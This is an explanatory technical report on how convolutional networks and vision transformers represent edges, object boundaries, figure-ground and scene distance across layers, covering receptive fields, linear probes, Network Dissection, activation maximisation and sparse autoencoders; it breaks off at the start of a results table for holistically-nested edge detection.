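# Semantic structure across the layers of vision transformers and convolutional networks

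## How convolutional networks and vision transformers process an image

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. ImageNet, the usual training set, has about 1.28 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. A label such as "Labrador retriever" doesn't include the dog's outline, any distances, or what is behind the dog. The network computes its scores through a long series of intermediate results, one per layer. Researchers have spent over a decade searching those results for information that the labels lack, such as where objects end and which surface is in front.

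Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks (convnets) and vision transformers (ViTs). A convnet computes each part of a layer from a small window of the layer below. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on. A layer's depth is its position between input and output. Vision papers also use "depth" for the distance from the camera to a surface, which this report calls "scene distance".

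### One image in ResNet-50

A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products to produce one number. A layer has many kernels, so each position in its output holds a vector with one number per kernel. Each kernel uses the same weights at every position, so if a pattern moves, the response to it moves too. The stride is the distance between successive positions, and a stride of 2 halves the number of positions along each side.

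*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a convnet with fifty layers of weights. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An opening convolution with stride 2 reduces the grid to 112 by 112, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, reduces it to 56 by 56. The result then passes through four stages.

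| Stage | Blocks | Grid | Positions | Numbers per position | Pixels between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 256 | 4 |
| conv3 | 4 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 512 | 8 |
| conv4 | 6 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 1,024 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 2,048 | 32 |

Each stage has a quarter as many positions as the one before, and its vectors are twice as long. At the end, the network averages the 49 remaining vectors into one, and a final layer turns that vector into 1,000 class scores.

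Every block also has a shortcut that adds the block's input, $\mathbf{x}$, to the output of its convolutions, $\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x})$. The block outputs $\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{x}$, so it only has to learn a correction to its input. Kaiming He and colleagues added shortcuts to make very deep networks easier to train, but for anyone inspecting the layers, it matters more that a block's output contains its input as well as its own contribution.

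### How much of the image a unit can depend on

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. In a convnet this follows from the kernel sizes and strides alone, without running the network. Write $r$ for the width of the field in pixels, $k$ for the kernel size, $s$ for the stride, and $j$ for the accumulated stride, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. Starting from a single pixel, $r_0 = j_0 = 1$, each layer obeys

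$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\, j_{\ell-1}, \qquad j_\ell = j_{\ell-1}\, s_\ell .$$

A window of $k$ positions spans $k-1$ gaps, each $j$ pixels wide in the original image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives an equivalent formula that sums the widths of these gaps over all layers at once.

VGG-16, an older convnet, is a good worked example because it has no shortcut connections and only two kinds of layer before its classifier. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the network, which has thirteen 3 by 3 convolutions with stride 1, in five groups, and a 2 by 2 max-pooling layer with stride 2 after each group. The name conv3_3 means the third convolution of the third group.

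| Layers | Kernel | Accumulated stride at input | Pixels each layer adds | Field width after each layer | Output grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1, conv1_2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3, 5 | 224 |
| pool1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 112 |
| conv2_1, conv2_2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10, 14 | 112 |
| pool2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 56 |
| conv3_1 to conv3_3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 24, 32, **40** | 56 |
| pool3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 28 |
| conv4_1 to conv4_3 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 60, 76, **92** | 28 |
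| pool4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 100 | 14 |
| conv5_1 to conv5_3 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 132, 164, **196** | 14 |
| pool5 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 212 | 7 |

*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the same widths. A 40-pixel square covers about 3% of the image, a 92-pixel square about 17%, and a 196-pixel square about 77%. A unit at conv3_3 may respond to an eye or a tuft of fur, but no amount of training can make it respond to the whole of a dog that fills half the frame, because most of the dog's pixels never reach it.

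In ResNet-50, the shortcuts create many routes from a pixel to a unit, and the longest route determines the width of the unit's receptive field. The same recursion gives widths of 35, 99, 291 and 483 pixels at the ends of the four stages, and Araujo, Norris and Sim also report 483 for the last stage. At that width, the field extends so far beyond the image that every position on the 7 by 7 grid can depend on every pixel.

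These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field have more routes to the unit, so they influence it more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

### The same image in ViT-B/16

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from machine translation, to images with as few changes as they could. In the name ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the base model size and 16 is the side of a patch in pixels. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so with $P = 16$ a 224 by 224 image yields 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid.

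Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A single learned linear map turns them into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The model adds a learned vector to each token to mark the patch's position in the image. It also puts one vector that doesn't come from a patch, the CLS token (short for "class"), at the start of the sequence. The resulting 197 vectors pass through 12 blocks, and the classifier uses only the CLS token from the last block.

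A block has two parts. In the attention part, tokens exchange information by a method that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out for text. The model computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key by a dot product, scales the results and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key,

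$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every block, each with its own learned maps to queries, keys and values. The other part of the block is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which transforms each token separately, so information moves between patches only through attention.

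Any token can attend to any other, so a patch token's receptive field grows from 16 pixels across to the entire image in one block. A convnet needs a stack of layers to cover the same area. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, measures how far across the image the heads of a trained model actually attend.

A convnet's sliding window processes neighbouring pixels together, but a ViT has almost no built-in information about which patches are neighbours. Without the position vectors, shuffling the patches would only reorder the patch outputs in the same way. The position vectors start training with no information about the two-dimensional arrangement, so the model has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

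A ViT has shortcuts too, around both parts of every block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, writing about language models, gave the running sum that results the name "residual stream". For one token after 12 blocks it is

$$\mathbf{z}_{12} = \mathbf{z}_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} (\mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{m}_\ell),$$

where $\mathbf{z}_0$ is the patch vector plus its position vector, $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ the contribution of attention in block $\ell$ and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ that of the MLP. Whatever one block adds stays in the sum until a later block cancels it, so block 9 can use something from block 2 directly. ResNet-50 has a rougher version of this. It applies a nonlinear function after each addition, which sets negative values to zero, and where the grid shrinks, a linear projection replaces the plain copy.

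### Two meanings of "resolution"

People use "resolution" for two properties of a layer that don't always change together. One is grid resolution, the number of positions at which the layer stores separate vectors. The other is the size of the structure those vectors describe, which can range from a streak of fur to a whole dog.

A convnet changes both with depth. By the time a ResNet-50 unit can depend on the whole dog, only 196 or 49 positions remain. A plain ViT has 196 patch tokens after block 1 and 196 after block 12, so if its later tokens describe larger things, the entire change is in the content of the vectors. A token on the dog's ear could go from describing brown fur to describing a dog without moving or merging with its neighbours. (Some later transformers do merge patches between stages, hence "plain".)

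A visualization of the last stage of ResNet-50 looks blocky because its positions lie 32 pixels apart, regardless of what the vectors contain. The coarse grid can still hold fine detail, since each vector has 2,048 numbers, enough to record where a contour crosses its cell.

Smaller patches or a larger image give a ViT a finer grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, ViT-L/16, on 512-pixel images, which makes 1,024 patches. This takes much more computation, because attention compares all pairs of tokens and the number of pairs rises about 27-fold. The position vectors also no longer match the grid, so the model needs interpolated ones.

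### What there is to find in a photograph

In a photograph of a living room, a brown dog lies on a striped rug in front of a brown sofa. A chair leg near the camera crosses the dog's body, so the head shows on one side of the leg and the hindquarters on the other.

An *edge* is any abrupt change of brightness or colour. An *object boundary* is a contour where one object ends. The stripes on the rug produce dozens of edges, but these are not object boundaries. The line of the dog's back is an object boundary, even where the dog and sofa are the same brown and there is almost no edge to detect.

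*Figure-ground organisation* assigns regions to a foreground object or to its surroundings. Along the dog's back, the dog is the figure and the sofa continues behind it, but at the chair leg the dog continues behind the leg. Even a perfect map of boundaries would not show which side of each line is the figure.

*Object binding* is the representation of which patches belong to the same object. The dog's head and hindquarters belong together although the leg separates them. If a second brown dog lay next to the first, every patch on either animal would be labeled "dog", so the category of a patch would not be enough to determine which dog it belonged to.

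*Scene distance* is how far each surface is from the camera, perhaps one metre for the chair leg and three for the sofa. *Scene layout* is how surfaces and objects are arranged in space. It includes distance, but also facts like the rug lying flat on the floor and the dog being between the rug's far edge and the camera.

To test a network for any of these, a researcher must first turn it into labels, usually one per patch, and the labels are never exact. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) did this for boundaries and scene distance. The boundary labels came from BSDS500, a set of photographs on which several people had traced contours. A patch was positive if any of its 256 pixels lay on a contour that most of the annotators had drawn, so a contour that clips the corner of a patch counts as much as one that cuts it in half. The distance labels came from NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor scenes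 with measured distances, which were averaged over each patch. In the living room, a patch half on the dog and half on the sofa would get a distance between the two, where there is no surface.

### What the network was trained to do

Architecture limits what a layer can contain, but within those limits its content depends heavily on the training objective, the quantity that training optimises. Four families of objectives recur in the literature, and each can be illustrated by one well-known model.

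The supervised ViT learns to assign labels to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained versions on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k (14 million images, 21,000 classes) and on Google's in-house JFT set of 303 million images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together so that the vector for a picture is close to the vector for its own caption and far from the vectors for other captions.

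DINO, which Facebook published the same year, learns without labels or captions to make its outputs *agree across views*. Two copies of the network receive different crops of one photograph, and training pulls the first copy's output toward the second's. The second copy's weights are a slow running average of the first's. MAE, the masked autoencoder, also from Facebook in 2021, learns to *restore masked patches*. It hides three quarters of the patches, encodes the rest, and uses a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels.

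Architecture and objective are separate choices, and CLIP and DINO each have both ResNet-50 and ViT versions. The objectives also differ in which tokens they act on. The supervised ViT computes its loss from the final CLS token alone. Nothing uses the patch tokens after the attention step of block 12, so whatever that block adds to them has no effect on the class scores, and training does not directly shape it. The standard ViT versions of CLIP and DINO also compute their loss from the CLS token. MAE's loss depends on the patch tokens, because its decoder reconstructs the image from them. ResNet-50 averages all 49 final positions, so each contributes directly to the score.

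### Linear probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, the most common way to test a layer for one of these properties. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs labelled images through it and stores the vectors $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer. They then fit a linear model, $\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$, to predict the property from the vector, and score it on images not used for fitting. For a ViT-B/16 patch token, the probe has 768 weights and one constant, which are the same for all patches. Repeating this at every layer shows how the probe's score changes with depth.

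The probe has to be weak for the test to mean much. The pixels contain all the information the network extracts from the image, so a powerful enough probe with access to all of them could work out the distances on its own. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so if it succeeds, earlier computation has already put the property into a form that such a sum can recover. Failure proves less, because the property may be present in a form that only a nonlinear model can extract.

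A probe's success shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the network uses it. The researcher supplies the labels used to fit the probe, and the network never has them. Suppose the tokens after block 6 encode scene distance along the direction $\mathbf{w}$, but every later layer ignores that direction. The probe would score just as well as if those layers used it, even though deleting the distance signal would not change the class scores.

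A probe may succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the scene. In indoor photographs, objects near the bottom of the frame tend to be closer to the camera, so a probe can predict distance moderately well from the position vectors alone. To control for this, Sanghavi fits the same probes to a ViT with random weights and counts only the improvement over that baseline. This comparison doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Testing that requires changing the component along $\mathbf{w}$ while the network is running and checking whether the class scores change.

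## What single units and learned features respond to at each depth

In a convnet, each kernel in a layer produces a grid of numbers that maps where in the image it responds. Researchers call a kernel together with its map a unit. The oldest way to study a trained network is to find out what raises the values of individual units.

### Projecting a response back to pixels

First-layer kernels act directly on pixels, so their weights can be displayed as small pictures. Deeper kernels act on the outputs of other kernels, so their weights don't form recognizable pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) addressed this problem with a "deconvnet", which runs a trained network's operations in reverse. Their network had eight layers and closely followed AlexNet, the convnet that won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

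They put an image through the network, chose one activation in one layer, and set every other activation in that layer to zero. Three operations then carried the signal down a layer, and they repeated these until they reached the pixels:

- *Unpooling.* On the way up, the deconvnet stores the position of the largest value in each max-pooling window (a "switch"). On the way down, it puts the value back there.
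- *Rectification.* Negative values become zero, as they do in the forward direction.
- *Filtering.* The layer's own kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value back over the positions it came from.

For each unit, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation set and displayed projections of the structure that caused them, next to the original image crops. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 units responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole keyboards and whole dogs in varying poses. One layer 5 unit responded to the grass behind the objects, even though the network was trained only on object labels. The projections revealed this, whereas the nine crops seemed to have little in common.

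The projections look convincing partly because the switches come from the photograph itself, so the output keeps some of the photograph's layout. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that in a network without max-pooling, which has no switches to store, the method produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects more generally that the reading of such pictures is subjective and usually rests on inspection by the people who invented the method.

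Zeiler and Fergus ran one check that didn't rely on visual judgment. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded a unit's activity at each position. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the region highlighted by the projection. The same test showed that a strongly active unit need not matter much to the class score. In one photograph, the most active layer 5 unit responded to human faces, but the score for the correct class fell when the square covered the dog.

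### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

ImageNet labels name objects, so it isn't very surprising that a network trained on them has units that respond to dogs. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed that explanation by studying a network trained without object labels. They compared two copies of the AlexNet design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a set of 2.4 million photographs labeled with 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery".

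They first measured how much of the image each unit actually depends on. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, placing an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels in a different position in each copy. A large change in the unit's response meant that the covered part of the image mattered. They mapped these changes for each image, centred the maps on the unit's position, and averaged them to get an empirical receptive field.

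| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The theoretical width of a unit's receptive field grows tenfold from pool1 to pool5, but the measured width grows only fourfold. At pool5, a typical unit uses about a seventh of the area of its theoretical receptive field. The training set barely affected these sizes, but it strongly affected what the units responded to.

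To find out what each unit responded to, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. In every layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Simple elements and colours were more common themes at pool1 and pool2, while objects and scenes were more common at conv4 and pool5. Units that responded to object parts were most common around conv4 in the network trained on ImageNet.

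At pool5 of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units (55%) detected objects. Objects here included grass, floor and sky as well as buildings, which had 15 units. The number of units per object correlated much more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This suggests that object detectors arise because they help with the task, whether or not the labels name the objects.

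These units detect objects much better than they outline them. For beds, the average precision was 81%, but the highlighted regions overlapped the labeled regions by only 25%. For sofas, the overlap was 11%.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced crowd workers, who are slow and choose their own words, with Broden, a data set that combines several image collections and has labels for nearly every pixel. The labels cover 11 colours, 47 textures, 32 materials, 234 object parts, 584 objects and 468 scenes. The method treats each unit as if it were a program for marking one of these concepts in an image, and scores how well it does so.

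For a unit $k$, the procedure first collects its activations at all positions in all images and finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image by interpolation and keeps the pixels at or above $T_k$. This gives a binary mask $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ for each image $\mathbf{x}$. Given the labeled mask $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ for a concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union across the whole data set:

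$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}.$$

Suppose the data set has two images. In the first, a dog covers 40 pixels and the unit's mask covers 12, of which 8 are on the dog. The intersection is 8 and the union is 40 + 12 − 8 = 44. The second image has no dog, and the unit's mask covers 4 pixels, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 4. The unit's score for "dog" is 8 / (44 + 4), or about 0.17.

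A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the unit takes the label of the highest-scoring one. A layer's total is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in that layer.

The cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds for large objects, because the 0.5% threshold limits how high a unit can score on them. If dogs filled 10% of all pixels, a unit whose mask lay entirely on dogs could score at most 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. Passing therefore means that the unit's strongest responses fall mostly on dogs. The mask need not follow the dog's outline, so a unit that responds only to noses could pass as a dog detector.

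In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated conv1 and conv2, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared at conv5. This agrees with the earlier studies, and the method relies less on an investigator's judgement. The automatic labels were imperfect, particularly in early layers. Human raters accepted 37% of them as good descriptions at conv1 and 71% at conv5. Broden also has no label for an object boundary, a figure or a distance. A unit that responded perfectly to the line of the dog's back would have had no matching concept, so the method's counts don't measure how common such units are.

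Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts align with individual units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position of conv5, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation, and a linear probe would do equally well on it. But the number of distinct concepts matched by individual units fell by 80%. This suggests that concepts in this network tend to line up with individual units, a property separate from what information the layer as a whole contains.

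Networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, and ResNet had more than AlexNet. Several AlexNets trained without labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Those tasks predate DINO and CLIP, so the result doesn't apply to them.

### Synthetic images and their reliability

A unit's favourite photographs can mislead. If dogs usually stand on grass, photographs alone won't settle whether a unit responds to the dog or to the grass. Activation maximisation avoids photographs altogether. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in whatever direction most increases the unit's activation $f(\mathbf{x})$, with the network's weights fixed:

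$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, argue that this separates the things that cause a response from the things that merely accompany it.

Optimizing an image's pixels directly to excite a unit mostly produces fine-grained noise with no recognizable pattern. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore changed the image's frequency components instead, and randomly shifted, scaled and rotated the image at each of 1,000 steps so that only patterns able to survive these changes could build up. In MobileNet, a small convnet, early layers produced edges and stripes, middle layers produced honeycombs and grids, and late layers produced shapes like fur and eyes. In ViT-B/16, layers 1 and 2 produced dots and stripes, and by layer 5 the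 patterns had spread over the whole image and become hard to name. These descriptions are again the researchers' own.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They altered networks so that the synthetic image for a unit showed an arbitrary picture, without changing how the unit responded to ordinary photographs. They also found that in unaltered networks, synthetic images and photographs produce quite different patterns of activity in the layers leading to the unit. A synthetic image can therefore show what excites a unit most and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs. The obvious remedy is to check every synthetic image against real ones, but this brings back the problem of the dog and the grass. Most recent work on transformers relies on real photographs.

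### How InceptionV1 builds a boundary unit

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the early units of InceptionV1, a 2014 Google convnet also known as GoogLeNet, into families. One family, in the first half of the network, responds to object boundaries. The weights between layers show that these units take input from line detectors, colour-contrast detectors and high-low frequency detectors, an unusual group in the previous layer.

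Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, traced how these detectors work. Each unit responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and smooth, slowly changing brightness on the other, a pattern that often occurs where a sharp foreground object meets a blurred background. The unit gets this preference from its weights, which are positive for fine-detail units on one side and negative for them on the other, with the signs reversed for smoothness units.

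A toy version needs only four weights. Let $H$ be the response of a fine-detail unit and $L$ that of a smoothness unit, on the left and right of the field:

$$u = H_{\text{left}} - H_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{left}} + L_{\text{right}}.$$

Along the back of the living-room dog, the fur is on the left and an out-of-focus sofa is on the right. The inputs there might be $H = 5$ and $L = 1$ on the left, and $H = 1$ and $L = 4$ on the right, so $u = 5 - 1 - 1 + 4 = 7$. In the middle of the fur, both sides have $H = 5$ and $L = 1$, so $u = 0$. The unit responds at the boundary even though the dog and the sofa are the same brown.

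The network learned this cue for boundaries without boundary labels, because the cue helped with classification, and the weights show directly what it is built from. The cue is fallible, since a jumper with a knitted front and smooth sleeves would also excite the unit along the seam. This is presumably one reason the boundary units combine several kinds of input.

### Sparse autoencoders

A coordinate of a ViT token, usually called a neuron, is much less reliable to study than a convnet unit because it often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more properties to represent than coordinates, so it represents each property as a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and these directions overlap. The overlaps cause little interference because only a few properties apply to any one patch. Directions are therefore better to study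 than single neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can find them without labels.

The autoencoder is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites a token vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In one common version,

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i z_i\, \mathbf{d}_i .$$

The encoder computes a score for each of many thousands of features and keeps only the $k$ largest. Each feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and training adjusts the directions so that the sum $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$. A patch on the dog's ear might be encoded as a large amount of "brown fur", some "animal ear" and a little "upper left of the frame". A person names each feature afterwards by looking at the patches where it is most active, so the old complaint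 about subjective readings applies here too.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the fullest account by layer. It uses a separate autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 (a successor to DINO, also trained without labels). Annotators named 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 outsiders found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer.

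Features in vision transformers appear in a similar order to those in convnets, with colours and lines in early layers and object parts and whole objects in late ones. The second layer of the supervised ViT has curve detectors, each tuned to one angle. Together they cover all angles, as similar units do in convnets. At layer 5, one feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

The patch grid also affects what features respond to. One first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner when it fits inside a single patch, but not when it crosses a patch border. A convnet kernel slides over the image, so it doesn't miss patterns at that scale because of where they fall. Many early features respond only to position, such as one row or column of the grid, and these position features become more diffuse in deeper layers.

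Raters found the middle layers hardest to interpret. Example features from these layers respond to scene layout, including the narrow space between two objects and vanishing points, where parallel lines in a scene appear to meet. If these examples are typical, the layers most informative about layout are also the ones where people agree least about what a feature means.

Autoencoder studies of the same model family don't always agree. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports little feature activity in the early layers of a 40-layer DINOv2. By layer 24, most features responded either to a single ImageNet class or to many dissimilar classes. At layer 36, there were 90 features that each covered every class in a broader group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The late-layer results fit the general pattern, but the low early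 activity is hard to reconcile with the nameable early features in the other study. Differences in model size and autoencoder settings may explain the disagreement.

The number of concepts an autoencoder finds in an image patch depends partly on how many active features the researcher allows. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for every layer of the base-sized CLIP and DINO models, with 49,152 features each. In a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, a good reconstruction of one patch took more than 500 active features, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small, a language model. With only 64 or 128 allowed, single features still mixed unrelated concepts. Larger patches hold more, which may explain some of the difference between the two models.

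Joseph and colleagues also measured the proportion of features that ever became active. It rose with depth for the CLS token and fell for patch tokens, which they take as a sign that information moves from the patches to the CLS token. The decline in patch tokens could also occur because CLIP's loss depends only on the final CLS token, so training puts less direct pressure on patch tokens in later layers.

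Features also form at different times in training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) fitted autoencoders to the CLS token at each layer and at many points in training. They tracked each feature by checking whether the same images activated it at another layer or time. Early in training, features often moved to a different layer, more often an earlier one than a deeper one, and the deeper layers settled first. Zeiler and Fergus saw the reverse in their convnet, where the lower layers converged within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and the upper layers needed 40 to 50. The two results don't directly conflict, because the CLS token starts with no image content and has little chance to gather any in the first few layers. Patch tokens might behave differently. Järve and colleagues treat autoencoder features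 only as candidates, because the features can change between runs, split into several related ones or blend different things.

### Contours and distance in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features for the output tokens of a base-sized DINOv2, so their results describe only the end of the network. On average, eight features are active per token. To make the dictionary more stable between runs, they required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real token vectors. They then fitted linear probes for three tasks and calculated how much each feature contributed to each probe.

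For segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which category, the 50 most important features all responded along object contours. Some responded most to animal ears, others to the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. Their directions were unusually close together, so contours may occupy a small region of the model's representation space. This is good evidence that DINOv2 represents object boundaries, especially since the dictionary was learned without boundary labels. It is weaker evidence about figure-ground organisation, since a feature equally active on both sides of a contour would also respond along it.

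To study scene distance, researchers altered images to remove one kind of cue at a time, for example by blurring away shadows or keeping only sharp lines, and recorded which of the top 100 features changed. One main group of features depended on perspective, such as converging lines, and another on shadows and gradual changes in light. A third responded to abrupt changes between detailed and smooth regions, much like the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1. Some features mixed several cues. Painters use all three cues to suggest distance on a flat canvas, so these features show that the model detects evidence of distance, but not necessarily distance itself.

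For many classes, one of the most important features in the classification probe was active everywhere except on the object. A "rabbit" feature of this type would be active across the lawn but not on the rabbit. It disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit, so it was not simply detecting background. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. In effect, they mark a patch as surroundings, given that a certain object is somewhere in the image, which is closer to figure-ground organisation than what the contour features do. They can also make heatmaps misleading, because a map of this feature would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their lawns, when the signal depends on the rabbit.

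Some features did not depend on image content. Three were active across the entire data set and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Hundreds of others were active only on the registers, four extra tokens that, like the CLS token, do not correspond to any patch. These features responded to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur and lighting.

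### How large a concept is at each depth

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, measured how much of the image a concept covers, using the same method for convnets and transformers. Autoencoder features don't show this by themselves. For 50 images of a single class, they clustered the vectors at each layer into segments, starting at the last layer and working backwards. They then passed each segment through the network with the rest of the image set to zero, and grouped segments with similar vectors into concepts. The table gives the average segment size at four depths, as a percentage of the image.

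| Depth | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MViT | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Second | 11.9 | 6.8 | 15.2 | 24.4 |
| Third | 23.9 | 15.5 | 28.1 | 35.8 |
| Last | 47.9 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.1 |

MViT is a transformer that merges patches between stages. We can conclude little from the steady growth down each column, because the method cuts each layer's segments out of the next layer's, so segments can only get smaller towards the input. Kowal and colleagues say that sizes follow the receptive field by design. The differences between columns are more informative. At the first depth, segments in the plain ViT are more than twice as large as in ResNet-50, as expected when every patch can already exchange information with every other. The four depths don't correspond exactly between models, so the ratio is approximate.

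The number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, roughly a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end. Typically one was the object and the other its background. For "tow truck" in VGG-16, one covered the truck and the other covered the road, the trees, people and the car in tow. The figure of two may partly reflect the method, because the score used to choose the number of segments isn't defined for fewer than two. Any split of an image into two also gives an average segment size of 50%. But the clustering didn't force the split to fall between the object and its surroundings, as it usually did in networks trained only on class labels.

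## Boundaries, shape and scene layout read out by trained probes

Activation maps and sparse autoencoders reveal features in a layer, which a person then has to name. With a trained probe, the researcher chooses the property first. The probe can use all the numbers at one position, so it can find a property spread over hundreds of units, even when no single unit looks interesting. But the probe also learns from the labels, so a good score is only partly due to the network.

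### Edge maps from five layers of VGG-16

The early layer-by-layer readings of contours came from attempts to build a better edge detector. In *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*, Xie and Tu (2015) attached a small classifier, called a side output, to the last convolution in each of VGG-16's five groups. Each side output estimates the probability that each position in its layer lies on a contour, and interpolation enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. A learned weighted sum then combines the five maps into one.

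About 90% of the pixels in a typical photograph are not on a contour, so a classifier could be right about 90% of the time by never predicting a contour. To prevent this, the loss weights each contour pixel by $\beta$, the share of pixels that are not on a contour, and every other pixel by $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$, a contour pixel counts nine times as much as a non-contour pixel.

Xie and Tu tested the maps on 200 photographs from BSDS500. The F-score in the table combines precision (how much of the predicted contour is real) with recall (how much of the real contour the map includes).

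| Side output | Receptive field (pixels) | Pixels between neighbours | F-score | Average precision |
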